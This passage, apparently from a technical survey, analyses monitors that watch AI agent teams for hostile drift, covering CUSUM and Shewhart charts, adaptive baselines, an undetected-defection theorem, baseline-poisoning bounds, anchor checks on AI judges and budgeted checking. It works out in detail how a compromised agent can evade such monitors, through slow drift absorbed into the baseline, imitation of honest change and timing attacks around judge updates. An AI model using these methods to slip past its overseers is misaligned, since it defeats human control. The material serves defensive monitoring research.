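The purchasing company has to decide how many false alarms it can handle. Suppose it can investigate one a year, which sets γ at 365 daily summaries. Suppose an attack on the research agent begins once every 20 years on average and the monitor eventually catches every attack. Over 20 years, the company then gets about 20 false alarms and one real one, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are real.

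In general, if attacks begin every *A* days on average, the share of alarms that are real is

1 / (1 + *A*/γ).

When attacks are much rarer than false alarms, nearly all alarms are false, however well the detector separates hostile messages from honest ones. This happens even with hallucinations, which are far more common than attacks. In Itkin's data, a hallucination began about once every 230 clean tokens. With a false alarm every 100 tokens and only 24% of hallucination onsets caught, around nine in ten of the recurrent network's alarms would be false.

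The next table shows the company's options when *A* is 7,300 days. The delays come from the Brownian formulas for a steady tilt of 0.5. In the last column, neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the threshold is raised to keep γ the same.

| γ, in days | False alarms in 20 years | Share of alarms that are real | Delay, independent scores | Delay, correlated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
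| 365 | 20 | 5% | 24 days | 48 days |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 12% | 31 days | 69 days |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 58% | 49 days | 121 days |

When the drift is a slow 0.02 a day, a longer γ adds even less delay. With independent scores, the ramp formula gives a delay of about 45 days for a γ of 365 and 52 days for a γ of 10,000. The difference is small because the growing tilt soon supplies the extra evidence needed. On these figures, the company should choose a γ well above 365 unless a few weeks of biased orders would be very expensive.

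Each alarm could also trigger a second, independent check, such as having someone compare recent summaries with the delivery records. If the check cleared 90% of false alarms and confirmed 90% of real ones, about 55% of confirmed alarms would be real at a γ of 1,000, compared with 12% of alarms before the check. In Dubey's tests, recomputing an agent's stated total from the figures it had received caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the CUSUM monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Such a check can't find a late delivery that the agent left out of its summary unless someone specifies what every summary must contain.

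A long γ is hard to confirm from daily summaries alone. Even for a γ of 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 clean days without an alarm, which is more than eight years. It could collect clean summaries faster by rerunning the agent on archived documents in a trusted setting. But reruns on the same documents are not independent, and the company would have to start again whenever it changed the agent's model.

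## Adaptive baselines and how slow drift is absorbed into them

An honest agent's messages can change for reasons other than a new model, and any change makes a baseline estimated from old messages inaccurate. The usual remedy is to keep re-estimating the baseline from recent messages. This prevents repeated false alarms about honest change, but it also lets an adversary influence the baseline by influencing those messages.

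### Why honest agents change

Often the facts change. If supplier A improves its delivery times, an honest research agent should describe A more favorably, and a score for how strongly the summaries favor A should rise. Xie lists further causes in deployed systems: users ask for different things, the documents an agent retrieves change, and developers update the model or its refusal policy.

Long-running agents also change because their software summarizes or drops older material that no longer fits in context. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, cite recent studies in which agents lost track of constraints after such compression, or did worse as they kept working from memory. Information can also disappear when one agent hands work to another, even though every component reports success. In Şenol's dialogues, a growing conversation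 history was enough to make accuracy fall steeply.

There is little direct evidence on how soon such changes make a baseline useless. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, used the first 20 interactions of each workflow as a fixed baseline and found detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. But Rath simulated all 847 workflows, so this figure depends on the simulation's assumptions.

### Fixed and adaptive baselines

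A fixed baseline uses only messages from an initial period, while an adaptive baseline uses a sliding window of the last *w* messages.

A Shewhart chart judges each score separately. Suppose it raises an alarm when a score is more than 3 standard deviations above or below the baseline average. With an accurate baseline, about one honest message in 370 triggers a false alarm. If honest change then raises the average score by 1 standard deviation, a chart with a fixed baseline raises a false alarm on one message in 44. If the average rises by 3 standard deviations, half of messages trigger one. These extra false alarms continue until someone resets the baseline. CUSUM, as shown earlier, is even more sensitive to small errors in the baseline.

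With an adaptive baseline, the false-alarm rate returns to normal once the window contains only messages from after the change. Unfortunately, the baseline follows a slow attack in the same way. If the average score rises by *a* standard deviations with each message, the average of the previous *w* messages trails the current one by

*a*(*w* + 1)/2.

For a ramp of 0.001 standard deviations per message, this gap is about 0.1 with a window of 200 messages and about 1.0 with a window of 2,000. The gap stops growing once the ramp has filled the window. After 10,000 messages, the average score has moved 10 standard deviations from where it began, but it is only 0.1 above the baseline from the shorter window. The next table gives rough alarm rates at that point, ignoring random error in the baseline.

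| Situation | Gap, in standard deviations | Average messages per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 370 |
| Ramp, baseline from last 200 messages | 0.1 | 360 |
| Ramp, baseline from last 2,000 messages | 1.0 | 145 |
| Ramp, fixed baseline | 10 | 1 |

The 2,000-message window detects drift less well than expected from the gap of 1.0, because the ramp spreads out the scores inside the window. This raises the estimated standard deviation from 1 to about 1.15 and widens the alarm limits.

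A longer window also takes longer to adjust to benign change. After a benign jump of 1 standard deviation, both charts raise about twice as many false alarms as usual until their windows contain only messages sent after the jump, which takes 200 messages for the shorter window and 2,000 for the longer one. An adversary can cancel the benefit of a window ten times as long by drifting ten times as slowly.

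### A control chart for a team of agents

Helm and colleagues tested both kinds of baseline on their simulated team of five agents. In each round, their monitor embeds every agent's answers to the same questions, averaging the embeddings when an agent answers a question several times. Each agent then has one vector per question, and the distance between two agents' sets of vectors measures how differently they answered. The monitor can also compare an agent with itself in an earlier round.

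Multidimensional scaling uses these distances to map every agent in every round to a position on a line, so that agents that answered similarly lie close together. The monitor then compares the whole team's positions in different rounds and makes a second map, which gives each round a single coordinate. The sequence of these coordinates is the team's trajectory. The chart monitors the coordinate and raises an alarm when it is more than *k* standard deviations from the baseline average.

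In the first test, the correct answers changed over time and there was no adversary. With a fixed baseline from rounds 100 to 300, the trajectory later drifted below the baseline average and repeatedly crossed the lower alarm limit. With a baseline from the previous 200 rounds, the limits moved with the trajectory, which stayed mostly inside them.

The second test applied the adaptive chart to the compromised agent described earlier, which answered more and more often with a set phrase. When this increase took 10 rounds, the trajectory jumped and crossed the limits at both 2 and 3 standard deviations for several rounds in a row. When it took 800 rounds, or four windows, the limits rose with the trajectory, which stayed mostly inside them.

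To check that these results were not due to chance, Helm and colleagues ran three conditions 100 times each: no attack, a rise over 100 rounds and a rise over 800 rounds. Running a language model that many times would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple function that returns a stored answer if it finds one and "I don't know" otherwise. If the stored answer is the hostile phrase, the function repeats it with a probability of 80%, about as often as the honest language models had. In a comparison run, the function and the language model produced similar trajectories and nearly identical accuracy.

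The faster attack caused a clear burst of alarms with limits at 2, 3 and 5 standard deviations. The slower attack caused fewer alarms at every limit, and at 5 standard deviations the alarm rate was almost the same as with no attack.

The test was simpler than real use. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the adversary did not adapt to the monitor. The mapping also used data from all rounds at once, so the coordinate for round 400 depended partly on later rounds. A live monitor would have to build its map from an initial reference period and then keep it fixed. An adversary active during that period could distort the map used to judge the team afterwards.

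### Why a lasting shift disappears from view

Helm and colleagues prove in a lemma that the adaptive chart has only a limited time to detect a sudden, lasting shift. Suppose the honest values of the monitored statistic are independent and come from one continuous distribution, and an attack adds the same amount δ to every value from round *t*\* onward. Then from round *t*\* + *w* onward, the probability of an alarm is exactly the same as before the attack.

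The reason is that the chart looks only at

(*S* − μ̂)/σ̂,

where *S* is the current value and μ̂ and σ̂ are the average and standard deviation of the window. Once the window contains only values from after the attack began, both *S* and μ̂ include δ, so it cancels out. Adding a constant doesn't change σ̂ either.

Until then, the visible shift shrinks steadily. After *j* rounds, about *j*/*w* of the shift has entered the baseline, so the visible shift is roughly δ(1 − *j*/*w*). With a 200-round window, a shift of 2 standard deviations looks like 1.5 after 50 rounds and 0.5 after 150. The lemma covers only attacks that move the whole distribution by the same amount. An attack that also changed the distribution's shape could have a lasting effect on the alarm rate.

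CUSUM might seem to solve the problem, because it remembers earlier evidence. But it adds up deviations from the baseline, and if the baseline comes from a sliding window, the deviations themselves disappear. (The window-limited CUSUMs described earlier avoid this because they use the window to model the attack and keep the baseline fixed.)

The earlier CUSUM with a γ of 10,000 needs about 49 messages to detect a shift of 0.5 when its baseline is fixed. Its allowance is 0.25 and its threshold, in units of the score, is 14.3. If the baseline is instead taken from the last 200 messages, the gap between the shifted scores and the baseline falls below the allowance after 100 messages. By then the CUSUM's running total has risen to about 12.5 on average, just short of the threshold, and it then tends to fall. Random variation will often push the total over the threshold, but if that doesn't happen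 within the first few hundred messages, the attack has become part of the baseline.

CUSUM is more useful than a Shewhart chart against a ramp. A ramp of 0.001 per message keeps the gap at 0.1, which is below the allowance, but high scores still push the cumulative sum to the threshold more often than usual, so the average time to an alarm falls from 10,000 messages to about 1,500. An adversary can slow the ramp to 0.0001, which reduces the gap to 0.01 and raises the average time to an alarm to about 8,200 messages. Over 50,000 messages, the average score would then move by 5 standard deviations, but the defender would get about six alarms instead of the usual five. These estimates ignore random error in the baseline, which would add further false alarms.

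Helm and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that an adversary who keeps the gap below the allowance prevents evidence from building up. They suggest running both kinds of chart together, because an attack timed to evade one may not evade the other. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would keep accumulating evidence of the attack, but it would also accumulate honest change.

### The undetected-defection theorem

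Helm and colleagues then prove that, under certain assumptions, an adversary can shift the team's trajectory by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the alarm rate as close as desired to the honest rate. They still assume that honest values are independent and come from a fixed distribution. They also assume that, up to a budget of *B* hostile answers per compromised agent, the expected shift is roughly proportional to the number of hostile answers each one gives and is at least *C*₁ times that number. Finally, they assume that the shift becomes more predictable as the number of compromised agents grows, and that rarer hostile answers cause smaller changes from one round to the next.

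Suppose the adversary wants a shift of δ. Each compromised agent gives an average of 2δ/*C*₁ hostile answers, spread evenly over *L* windows. The probability of a hostile answer in any round is then

*p* = 2δ/(*C*₁*Lw*).

For example, if *C*₁ is 0.1 and the target shift is 1, each compromised agent gives 20 hostile answers. With a 200-round window, spreading them over 10 windows means one every 100 rounds, and spreading them over 1,000 windows means one every 10,000 rounds. In both cases, the expected shift is at least 2δ. The actual shift exceeds δ with a probability of at least 1 − η if the number of compromised agents is at least

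*n*₀ = (2σₐ²/δ²) ln(2/η),

where σₐ measures how much the shift varies by chance with one compromised agent. As *L* grows, the change within any single window approaches zero, so the probability of an alarm in each round approaches its honest value.

The shift can be at most *C*₁*B*/2, because the planned number of hostile answers must stay within the budget. The theorem can also require several compromised agents, for example eight for 95% confidence if σₐ equals the target shift. It may therefore not apply to the simulated team of five, which has only one compromised agent.

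Hiding the attack takes time. Helm and colleagues roughly estimate that halving the permitted increase in the alarm rate makes the attack take four times as long. The theorem limits only the probability of an alarm in each round, so over a very long attack, even a small increase could produce a noticeable number of extra alarms.

The assumption of a fixed honest distribution fits poorly with using an adaptive baseline, which is meant to track changes in honest behavior. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't hold in their simulation, and they expect a weaker version to be enough.

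The proportionality assumption is a bigger problem, because it implies that hostile answers never lose their effect. Twenty answers spread over 200,000 rounds would have to shift the team about as much as twenty spread over 2,000, which can't be true if honest agents forget false answers or replace them with newer ones. Suppose a false answer stays in use for 500 rounds and a compromised agent gives one every 10,000. Usually no false answer would be in use, so a very patient adversary would achieve almost nothing. How long false information survives in agents' memories therefore matters as much as the length of the monitor's window.

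### The learning-security tradeoff

Helm and colleagues summarize the problem as a tradeoff between two requirements, adaptivity and security. A monitor is adaptive if it doesn't raise more false alarms when agents respond to genuine changes in their environment, and secure if it detects hostile drift. According to their second theorem, the adaptive chart meets only the first requirement and the fixed chart meets only the second.

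The proof covers only the two failures. The adaptive chart fails on security because of the undetected-defection theorem. The fixed chart fails on adaptivity because an honest shift of more than *k* standard deviations triggers a false alarm in more than half of all rounds when values follow a bell curve. (Helm and colleagues state that the alarm probability approaches 1, but that is true only of the chance of at least one alarm over many rounds.) The proof doesn't show how quickly a fixed chart detects a small hostile shift, and a Shewhart chart may take a long time to do so.

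The theorem applies only to these two kinds of chart, but Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can meet both requirements against every adversary. They argue that any monitor that re-estimates its baseline from recent data will absorb a sufficiently slow attack. The conjecture is plausible for monitors that read only the stream of scores, because if honest and hostile changes produce the same scores, no calculation on those scores can distinguish them. A monitor with outside information, such as test questions with trusted answers, might be able to tell them apart. Helm and colleagues expect the tradeoff to persist even for monitors that can see agents' internal activations or tool calls, but they call this an open question.

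They also suggest that, conversely, a defender may be able to design a monitor for any fixed attack schedule that detects it, but they have not proved this either.

### Earlier attacks on retrained detectors

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes the same weakness in a detector for the Abilene backbone, a computer network. The detector learned from past traffic how the volume on the network's links normally varied, and raised an alarm when new traffic didn't fit that pattern. An attacker who controlled one node could add traffic while the detector was learning, so that a later attack would look normal.

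On clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. When the attacker added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links for one week, the detector missed 24%. In the slower "boiling frog" attack, the attacker increased traffic by 5% a week over three weeks and had a 50% chance of evading detection. A follow-up study, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, found that the slow approach needed much less added traffic and only moderately more time.

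*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reports a more encouraging result for a detector of attacks on a water treatment plant. The detector used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them, and raised an alarm when the reconstruction error was large. It was hard to mislead even when regularly retrained on new data. None of the ten attacks tested could get past it at full strength. Poisoning the training data worked for weakened versions of four attacks, but adding related sensors stopped three of these and lowering the alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

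Kravchik and Shabtai attributed this resistance partly to the strong internal structure of the data. Water levels, flows and pump settings constrain one another, so a false reading from one sensor conflicts with the others. Supplier summaries are much less constrained, so omitting a late delivery creates no such conflict.

Later work largely reversed the finding even for water plants. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) tested seven attacks on the same plant and found that most could succeed after poisoning. On artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any target. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the later study reconstructed the attacks from clean recordings.

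Lower alarm thresholds, longer input sequences, and the use of two detectors with different sequence lengths all made poisoning harder. In one test on artificial signals, misleading both detectors took 62 poisoned samples, compared with 8 and 5 for the individual detectors. Both autoencoder studies assumed that operators retrain only on data that raised no alarm. Excluding suspicious messages from the baseline is therefore not enough to stop slow poisoning, because the attacker can keep every message below the alarm threshold.

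### How far an attacker can move the baseline

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far poisoning can move a simple adaptive baseline. The detector keeps an average of past data points and raises an alarm when a new point is more than a fixed radius from that average. The attacker's best strategy is to place each hostile point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the intended attack. The next table gives the resulting shift, in detector radii, when the baseline starts with *n* points.

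| Baseline | Attacker's control of new data | Shift of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all past data | All of it | At most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) after *i* hostile points |
| Keeps a fixed number *n* of points | All of it | *i*/*n* after *i* hostile points |
| Keeps a fixed number *n* of points | A fraction ν | At most ν/(1 − ν) on average, however long the attack lasts |

With *n* = 1,000, moving the baseline by three radii takes about 19,000 hostile points if the detector keeps all past data, but only 3,000 if it keeps a fixed number of points. However, a detector that keeps all past data adapts more and more slowly to honest change. Kloft and Laskov also tested poisoning on real web traffic, using a detector that replaced the stored point nearest to each new one. The shift grew linearly in that test too, at about half the rate in the table.

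The last row is much more reassuring. Suppose the attacker has already shifted the baseline by *D* radii. New hostile points lie at *D* + 1, while honest points still average 0. The average new point is therefore ν(*D* + 1), and the baseline stops moving when this equals *D*:

*D* = ν(*D* + 1), so *D* = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the baseline by at most about 0.05 radii on average. The limit rises to 0.25 with 20% of the data and to 1 with 50%. Kloft and Laskov also account for honest points that the shifted detector wrongly rejects. If the system resets and stops learning whenever its false-alarm rate exceeds 1%, the limit for an attacker with 5% of the data rises slightly, to 0.063.

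This bound does not protect the purchasing company if the monitor keeps a separate baseline for each agent. An adversary who controls the research agent then controls all the data in that agent's baseline, so the second row applies. The third row applies only if the baseline combines messages from many agents and most of them are honest. Combining messages also has a drawback, because agents with different jobs naturally write different things.

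### When honest agents repeat hostile content

The bound assumes that honest data are independent and keep the same average throughout the attack. When honest agents repeat hostile content, their messages pull the baseline back less strongly.

A simple extension shows how much this can matter. Suppose that when the baseline has shifted by *D*, honest messages have shifted by β*D*, where β is between 0 and 1. The balance becomes

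*D* = ν(*D* + 1) + (1 − ν)β*D*,

which gives

*D* = ν/[(1 − ν)(1 − β)].

For an attacker who controls 5% of messages, the limit rises from 0.05 radii to 0.26 if β is 0.8, and to 1.05 if β is 0.95. If β is 1, nothing pulls the baseline back, so it can move any distance, though only by ν/*n* radii per message on average.

Helm and colleagues ran larger simulations that show how far hostile content can spread when honest agents repeat it. In one, 100 of 100,000 agents were compromised, and each agent could communicate with about 1,000 others. The agents exchanged answers to 500 questions, again with a simple function in place of the language model. With only 0.1% of agents compromised, the original bound would suggest a shift of about 0.001 radii, but after 2,000 rounds, 57% of the honest agents had the hostile phrase in memory. The adaptive chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs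 without an attack.

These two figures measure different things. An agent counts as contaminated if it has stored the phrase at all, even if it rarely uses it, so the 57% doesn't show how far the agents' answers or the baseline moved. When the agents had only 50 questions to share, a single compromised agent contaminated every honest agent, whatever the size of the network. In those runs, when the network had 1,000 or more agents, the monitor did raise alarms more often, at 1.4 to 1.8 times the rate without an attack.

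## Telling honest change from hostile change

A defender needs information beyond the scores to tell honest change from hostile change despite the learning-security tradeoff. This could be a description of how honest change affects the scores, or test items that honest change cannot affect.

### Two changes, one alarm

*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) studies a stream with a harmless "nuisance" change and a critical change, each at an unknown time. Only the critical change should raise an alarm. For example, a motor bearing's vibrations change when the motor's load changes, which is a nuisance change, and when the bearing fails, which is the critical one. For the company, the nuisance change might be a lasting improvement in A's deliveries, and the critical change might be the takeover of the research agent.

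Either change can come first, so the scores can follow four distributions:

| | Agent honest | Agent compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Before A improves | *f* | *g* |
| After A improves | *f*′ | *g*′ |

The mean time to false alarm must be at least γ no matter when A improves, and the detection delay is the worst case over both change points.

One obvious method is for the monitor to watch for the honest change and, once it finds one, switch its baseline from *f* to *f*′. Lau and Tay point out that any error in detecting the honest change carries over into the choice of baseline. If the compromised agent's scores look more like *f*′ than *f*, the monitor will eventually register an honest change and adopt the wrong baseline. It may then never detect the attack.

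Their own test compares complete explanations of the recent messages. For each recent starting point *k*, it calculates

*S*(*k*) = *H*(*k*) − *B*(*k*),

where *H*(*k*) is the log-likelihood of the messages since *k* under the better of two hostile explanations, all *g* or all *g*′. *B*(*k*) is their log-likelihood under the best honest explanation, which may switch from *f* to *f*′ at any message or not at all. The alarm comes when the largest *S*(*k*) reaches a threshold. An honest improvement rarely triggers it, because the honest explanation can place the switch wherever it fits best.

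The hostile side could also be allowed to switch partway through, but Lau and Tay removed that option to prove a guarantee. With a threshold of ln(2γ), the mean time to false alarm is at least γ, no matter when the honest change occurs. For a γ of 10,000, the threshold is 9.9, compared with 9.2 for ordinary CUSUM.

### When an attack imitates honest change

For large γ, the worst-case delay is at most about ln(2γ)/*I*, where *I* is the smallest of the four KL divergences of *g* and *g*′ from *f* and *f*′. An attack is therefore hard to detect if it resembles either honest distribution. The next table is an illustration with γ = 10,000. Honest scores average 0, A's improvement would raise the average to 1, and the standard deviation is always 1. The agent becomes compromised while A has not yet improved.

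| Hostile shift | Evidence per message against *f* | Evidence per message against *f*′ | First-order delay, in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.405 | about 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.005 | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | no detection |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 |

The smaller of the two evidence figures determines the delay, so a shift of 0.9 is as hard to detect as one of 0.1. By the same formula, an ordinary CUSUM designed for the 0.9 shift would need only about 23 messages, but it would also raise an alarm when A really improved.

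An attack that shifts the scores by exactly 1 matches the honest change, so no test on the scores can detect it. The match ends when A actually improves. If the two shifts add up, the average then rises to 2, which fits neither honest distribution.

Lau and Tay prove that their test is optimal for large γ if *g* is not too similar to *f*′, meaning that D(*g*‖*f*′) exceeds at least one of the other three divergences. If it doesn't, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, and the test still beat the two-step method in their simulations.

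The test requires the defender to know *f* and *f*′ exactly, although an extension allows unknown parameters in *g* and *g*′. It also assumes that the messages are independent and that there is at most one honest change, which is sudden and permanent. For their bearing experiment, Lau and Tay learned each distribution from 12,000 samples in an existing Case Western Reserve University data set, which covered normal and faulty bearings at both motor loads. Few companies would have comparable records of every honest change their agents might undergo. Each honest explanation that the defender adds also gives the adversary another one to imitate.

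The test works much better when the two kinds of change affect different features of the scores. Lau and Tay show that their condition always holds if honest change moves only the average and hostile change alters only the spread. A defender should therefore look for a statistic that honest change does not affect.

*OpenEvoShield* (2026) tries to separate the two by speed instead. This defense for agent teams updates its model of attacks about ten times as fast as its model of normal messages. In a 100-round simulation where both kinds of behavior changed, it detected 62% of attacks of new types in the last phase, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. This evidence is weak because the results come from single runs, the paper's checklist describes a different system, and the defense learns from the true label of each round, which a real defender wouldn't have. Speed is also a poor guide to slow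 drift, where hostile change can be as slow as honest change.

### Anchors and the guard window

An anchor is a test item with a fixed, trusted answer. News about supplier A can't change the correct summary of last year's documents, so if an agent summarizes those documents differently today, the agent itself has changed.

*Who Drifted* applies this idea to AI judges. Many companies monitor an AI product by having a strong language model score its outputs. When the scores fall, the product may have worsened, or the judge's provider may have updated the judge without notice.

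In the main monitor, a cheap judge scores every output and the strong judge scores a sample of them (30% in the main tests). The monitor runs an e-process, the betting method described earlier, for each combination of topic and quality criterion, and raises an alarm if the scores fall. Before monitoring starts, the defender sets aside 200 items with human ratings as anchors. After every fifth output, the current strong judge rescores one anchor chosen at random.

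A second set of e-processes bets that the judge has moved relative to the human ratings. With scores between 0 and 1, the gap on an anchor is

*G* = (judge's score − human rating + 1)/2.

Let *q* be the original judge's average gap. A bet of size λ that the judge has become harsher multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(*q* − *G*), and an opposite bet tests for a more lenient judge. The size of each bet depends only on earlier anchors. Five criteria and two directions make ten bets, so raising an alarm when any bet's capital reaches 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

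For example, suppose the judge originally agrees with the human raters, so that *q* is 0.5, and then starts scoring every anchor 0.25 lower. *G* falls to 0.375, and the largest permitted bet, λ = 2, multiplies the capital by 1.25 per anchor. The capital reaches 100 after 21 anchors, or 105 outputs. In the experiments, the median delay for a shift of this size was 120 outputs.

A guard window of *W* outputs turns the two alarms into a verdict:

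- If neither process raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or at most *W* outputs after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet for the next *W* outputs, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.

The window is needed because a changed judge also distorts the main monitor's scores, and the main monitor may react first. A decline in the product cannot affect the anchors, so the chance of a wrong "judge" verdict in that case is at most 10%, however long the window is. A longer window only delays "system" verdicts.

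### What the judge study found

The experiments used streams of 1,200 outputs with a change at output 300, and repeated each condition 60 times. One data set contained assistant answers and the other summaries.

In the first test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave scores up to 0.07 higher. The anchors detected the new version in 60 of 60 runs on assistant answers, after a median of 498 outputs, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With only 50 anchors and one check every 20 outputs, they detected it in 4 of 60 runs on each data set. The rule never attributed this change to the product, partly because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new judge raised them.

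A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered most scores, which made the product look worse. The study included 60 runs of this prompt with an unchanged product and 60 with a product that had really declined. The table shows in how many of these 120 runs the rule wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product alone.

| Guard window, in outputs | Assistant answers | Summaries |
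|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 5 |
| 150 | 18 | 1 |
| 300 | 10 | 0 |

With the longest window, the rule correctly attributed 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers. It did better on summaries because the stricter prompt lowered their scores more, so the anchors reacted sooner.

*Who Drifted* also compared the e-process with two standard tests on the same anchor scores. The rolling z-test is the repeated significance test mentioned earlier. Page–Hinkley is a relative of CUSUM, and its threshold was calibrated on 60 clean streams. These are the results for assistant answers.

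| Detector | False alarms, no change | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The 97% for the new version is lower than the 60 of 60 above, probably because it leaves out two alarms that came before the change. The z-test's detections mean little, given its false-alarm rate. Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but detected the new version no more often than it raised them. Its settings may have suited larger shifts, since it detected the artificial shift of 0.25 in every run.

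### From judges to compromised agents

The study shows that anchors can distinguish a changed judge from a changed product. It included no adversary, so it provides no direct evidence on whether anchors can expose a compromised agent.

The method carries over most directly to the company's own judge. If a language model scores how strongly each summary favors A, the company can keep a set of old summaries with human scores and have the judge rescore them regularly. It can build a second set of anchors for the research agent from archived documents, with trusted summaries, and compare the agent's new summaries with those by a fixed rule. The two sets would separate some causes of a rise in the daily scores:

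| Cause of the rise | Judge anchors | Agent anchors |
|---|---|---|
| A really improved | steady | steady |
| The judge changed | shift | steady |
| The agent's model changed, or an adversary altered its instructions | steady | shift |
| An adversary planted false documents among the agent's sources | steady | steady |

The first and last rows are identical. Agent anchors test how the agent treats given documents, so they can't show whether today's documents are true. To check that, the company needs independent evidence, such as its own delivery records. The third row also has both an honest and a hostile cause, but the company should know when it has updated its own agent.

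When the judge and the product change together, the guard-window rule reports only the change in the judge. Of the 110 correct attributions, 53 came from runs in which the product had also declined. This weakness matters more when there is an adversary, because an attack that began around the time of a judge update could pass as a side effect of the update. *Who Drifted* recommends suspending trust in the main monitor until the defender has re-anchored the judge. The company could then have the new judge rescore stored summaries from before and after the update, which would put the whole history on one scale and reveal any remaining drift.

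Anchors also have to react faster than the monitor they protect. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 outputs, the median delay in detecting an artificial shift of 0.25 rose from 120 outputs to 420, and the rule wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the product.

### Refitting on fresh labels

A defender can regularly find out the correct answers to a sample of new questions instead of repeating old ones. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) use these correct answers to estimate how reliable each member is in councils of three language models that propose answers, challenge one another and concede. Their method estimates how often each member supports each answer, depending on which answer is correct.

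These estimates become voting weights. In the simplest case, a member who is right with probability μ gets a weight of ln(μ/(1 − μ)). That is about 1.1 for a member who is right 75% of the time and −1.1 for one who is right 25% of the time, so the second member's endorsement counts against an answer. About 25 labeled tasks were enough to fit the weights on clean data.

Weights based on past behavior are dangerous if a member later turns hostile. When two of three members turned hostile after calibration, accuracy on true-or-false questions fell to 17%, compared with 37% for a simple majority vote. With one reliability estimate per member, refitting the weights on newer labeled tasks raised accuracy to 45% once the hostile behavior filled a fifth of the labeled window.

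Stan and Napoletano also use the refits to monitor drift. Their drift score is the average total variation distance between a member's old and new answer patterns. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a member goes from 75% right and 25% wrong to 65% and 35%, the distance is 0.10. Comparing two halves of the clean data gave a noise floor of 0.033, the score produced by chance alone.

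| Hostile share of the labeled window | Drift score | Multiple of the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.074 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.358 | 10.8 |

The score is almost exactly proportional to the hostile share. A window with a hostile share *s* mixes the old and new patterns, so its distance from the old pattern is *s* times the full distance between the two. That full distance is 0.358, so a window that is one-tenth hostile scores about 0.036, barely above the noise floor. Hostile behavior in less than about a tenth of the window can therefore go undetected.

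A slow drift can be harder to detect because it changes the pattern itself only slightly. If an adversary raises a member's error rate by three percentage points, the distance is 0.03, which stays below the floor even when the whole window is hostile. The defender should compare each refit with the original clean window so that small changes add up.

More labels lower the floor, which is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number. The 25 labels that are enough for setting weights are far too few here, because an accuracy of 75% estimated from them has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

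The labels help distinguish honest change from hostile change because they change when the facts do. If A's deliveries improve, the correct answers change too, so an agent that reports the improvement is still right. However, harder questions or a failing memory can also change an honest agent's error pattern, so a high drift score justifies an investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

### Spending a limited checking budget

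Human labels and strong judges cost too much to use on every message in a large system. In *Who Drifted*, the cheap judge costs $0.000195 per call and the strong judge $0.00156, so running the cheap judge on everything costs 12.5% as much as running the strong one. Adding strong-judge checks on 30% of outputs and an anchor check every five outputs raises the total to about 64%. For a team that sends a million messages a day, that is about $1,000 a day instead of $1,560. A cheaper setup costs 21%, or about $330 a day, but it missed most declines in the product.

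*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding when to use the better but more resource-intensive of two tests. The rule, called two-experiment CUSUM, starts at zero with the better test and adds up its evidence. If the total reaches ln γ, the monitor raises an alarm. If the total falls below zero, the monitor switches to the weaker test. It returns to the better test, with the total reset to zero, when evidence from the weaker test brings the total back above zero or after a set number of weaker tests in a row.

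The defender chooses that number, and how far below zero the total may go, to limit the share of costly tests when there is no attack. In a simulation where a change shifted the costly score by 1 standard deviation and the cheap score by 0.75, allowing at most 19 cheap tests in a row kept the costly share at about 10%, and allowing up to 200 kept it at about 1%.

Lubenia and Banerjee prove that the mean time to false alarm is still at least γ. They also prove that the worst-case delay is longer than that of a CUSUM that always uses the more resource-intensive test by at most a constant that doesn't grow with γ. For this theorem, they assume that the less resource-intensive test also responds to the change.

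The constant can be large for slow drift. Suppose the thorough test detects a shift of 0.1, the simple test's score doesn't react at all, and γ is 10,000. When the agent is honest, each run of thorough tests lasts about 15 messages before the total falls below zero, so limiting thorough tests to 10% of messages requires about 130 simple tests between runs. After the attack begins, the total still falls below zero about 13 times on average before it reaches the threshold. By this rough calculation, detection takes around 2,400 messages, compared with 605 if every message gets the thorough test. Thoroughly testing a random 10% of messages would take about 6,000, so the rule still helps a good deal.

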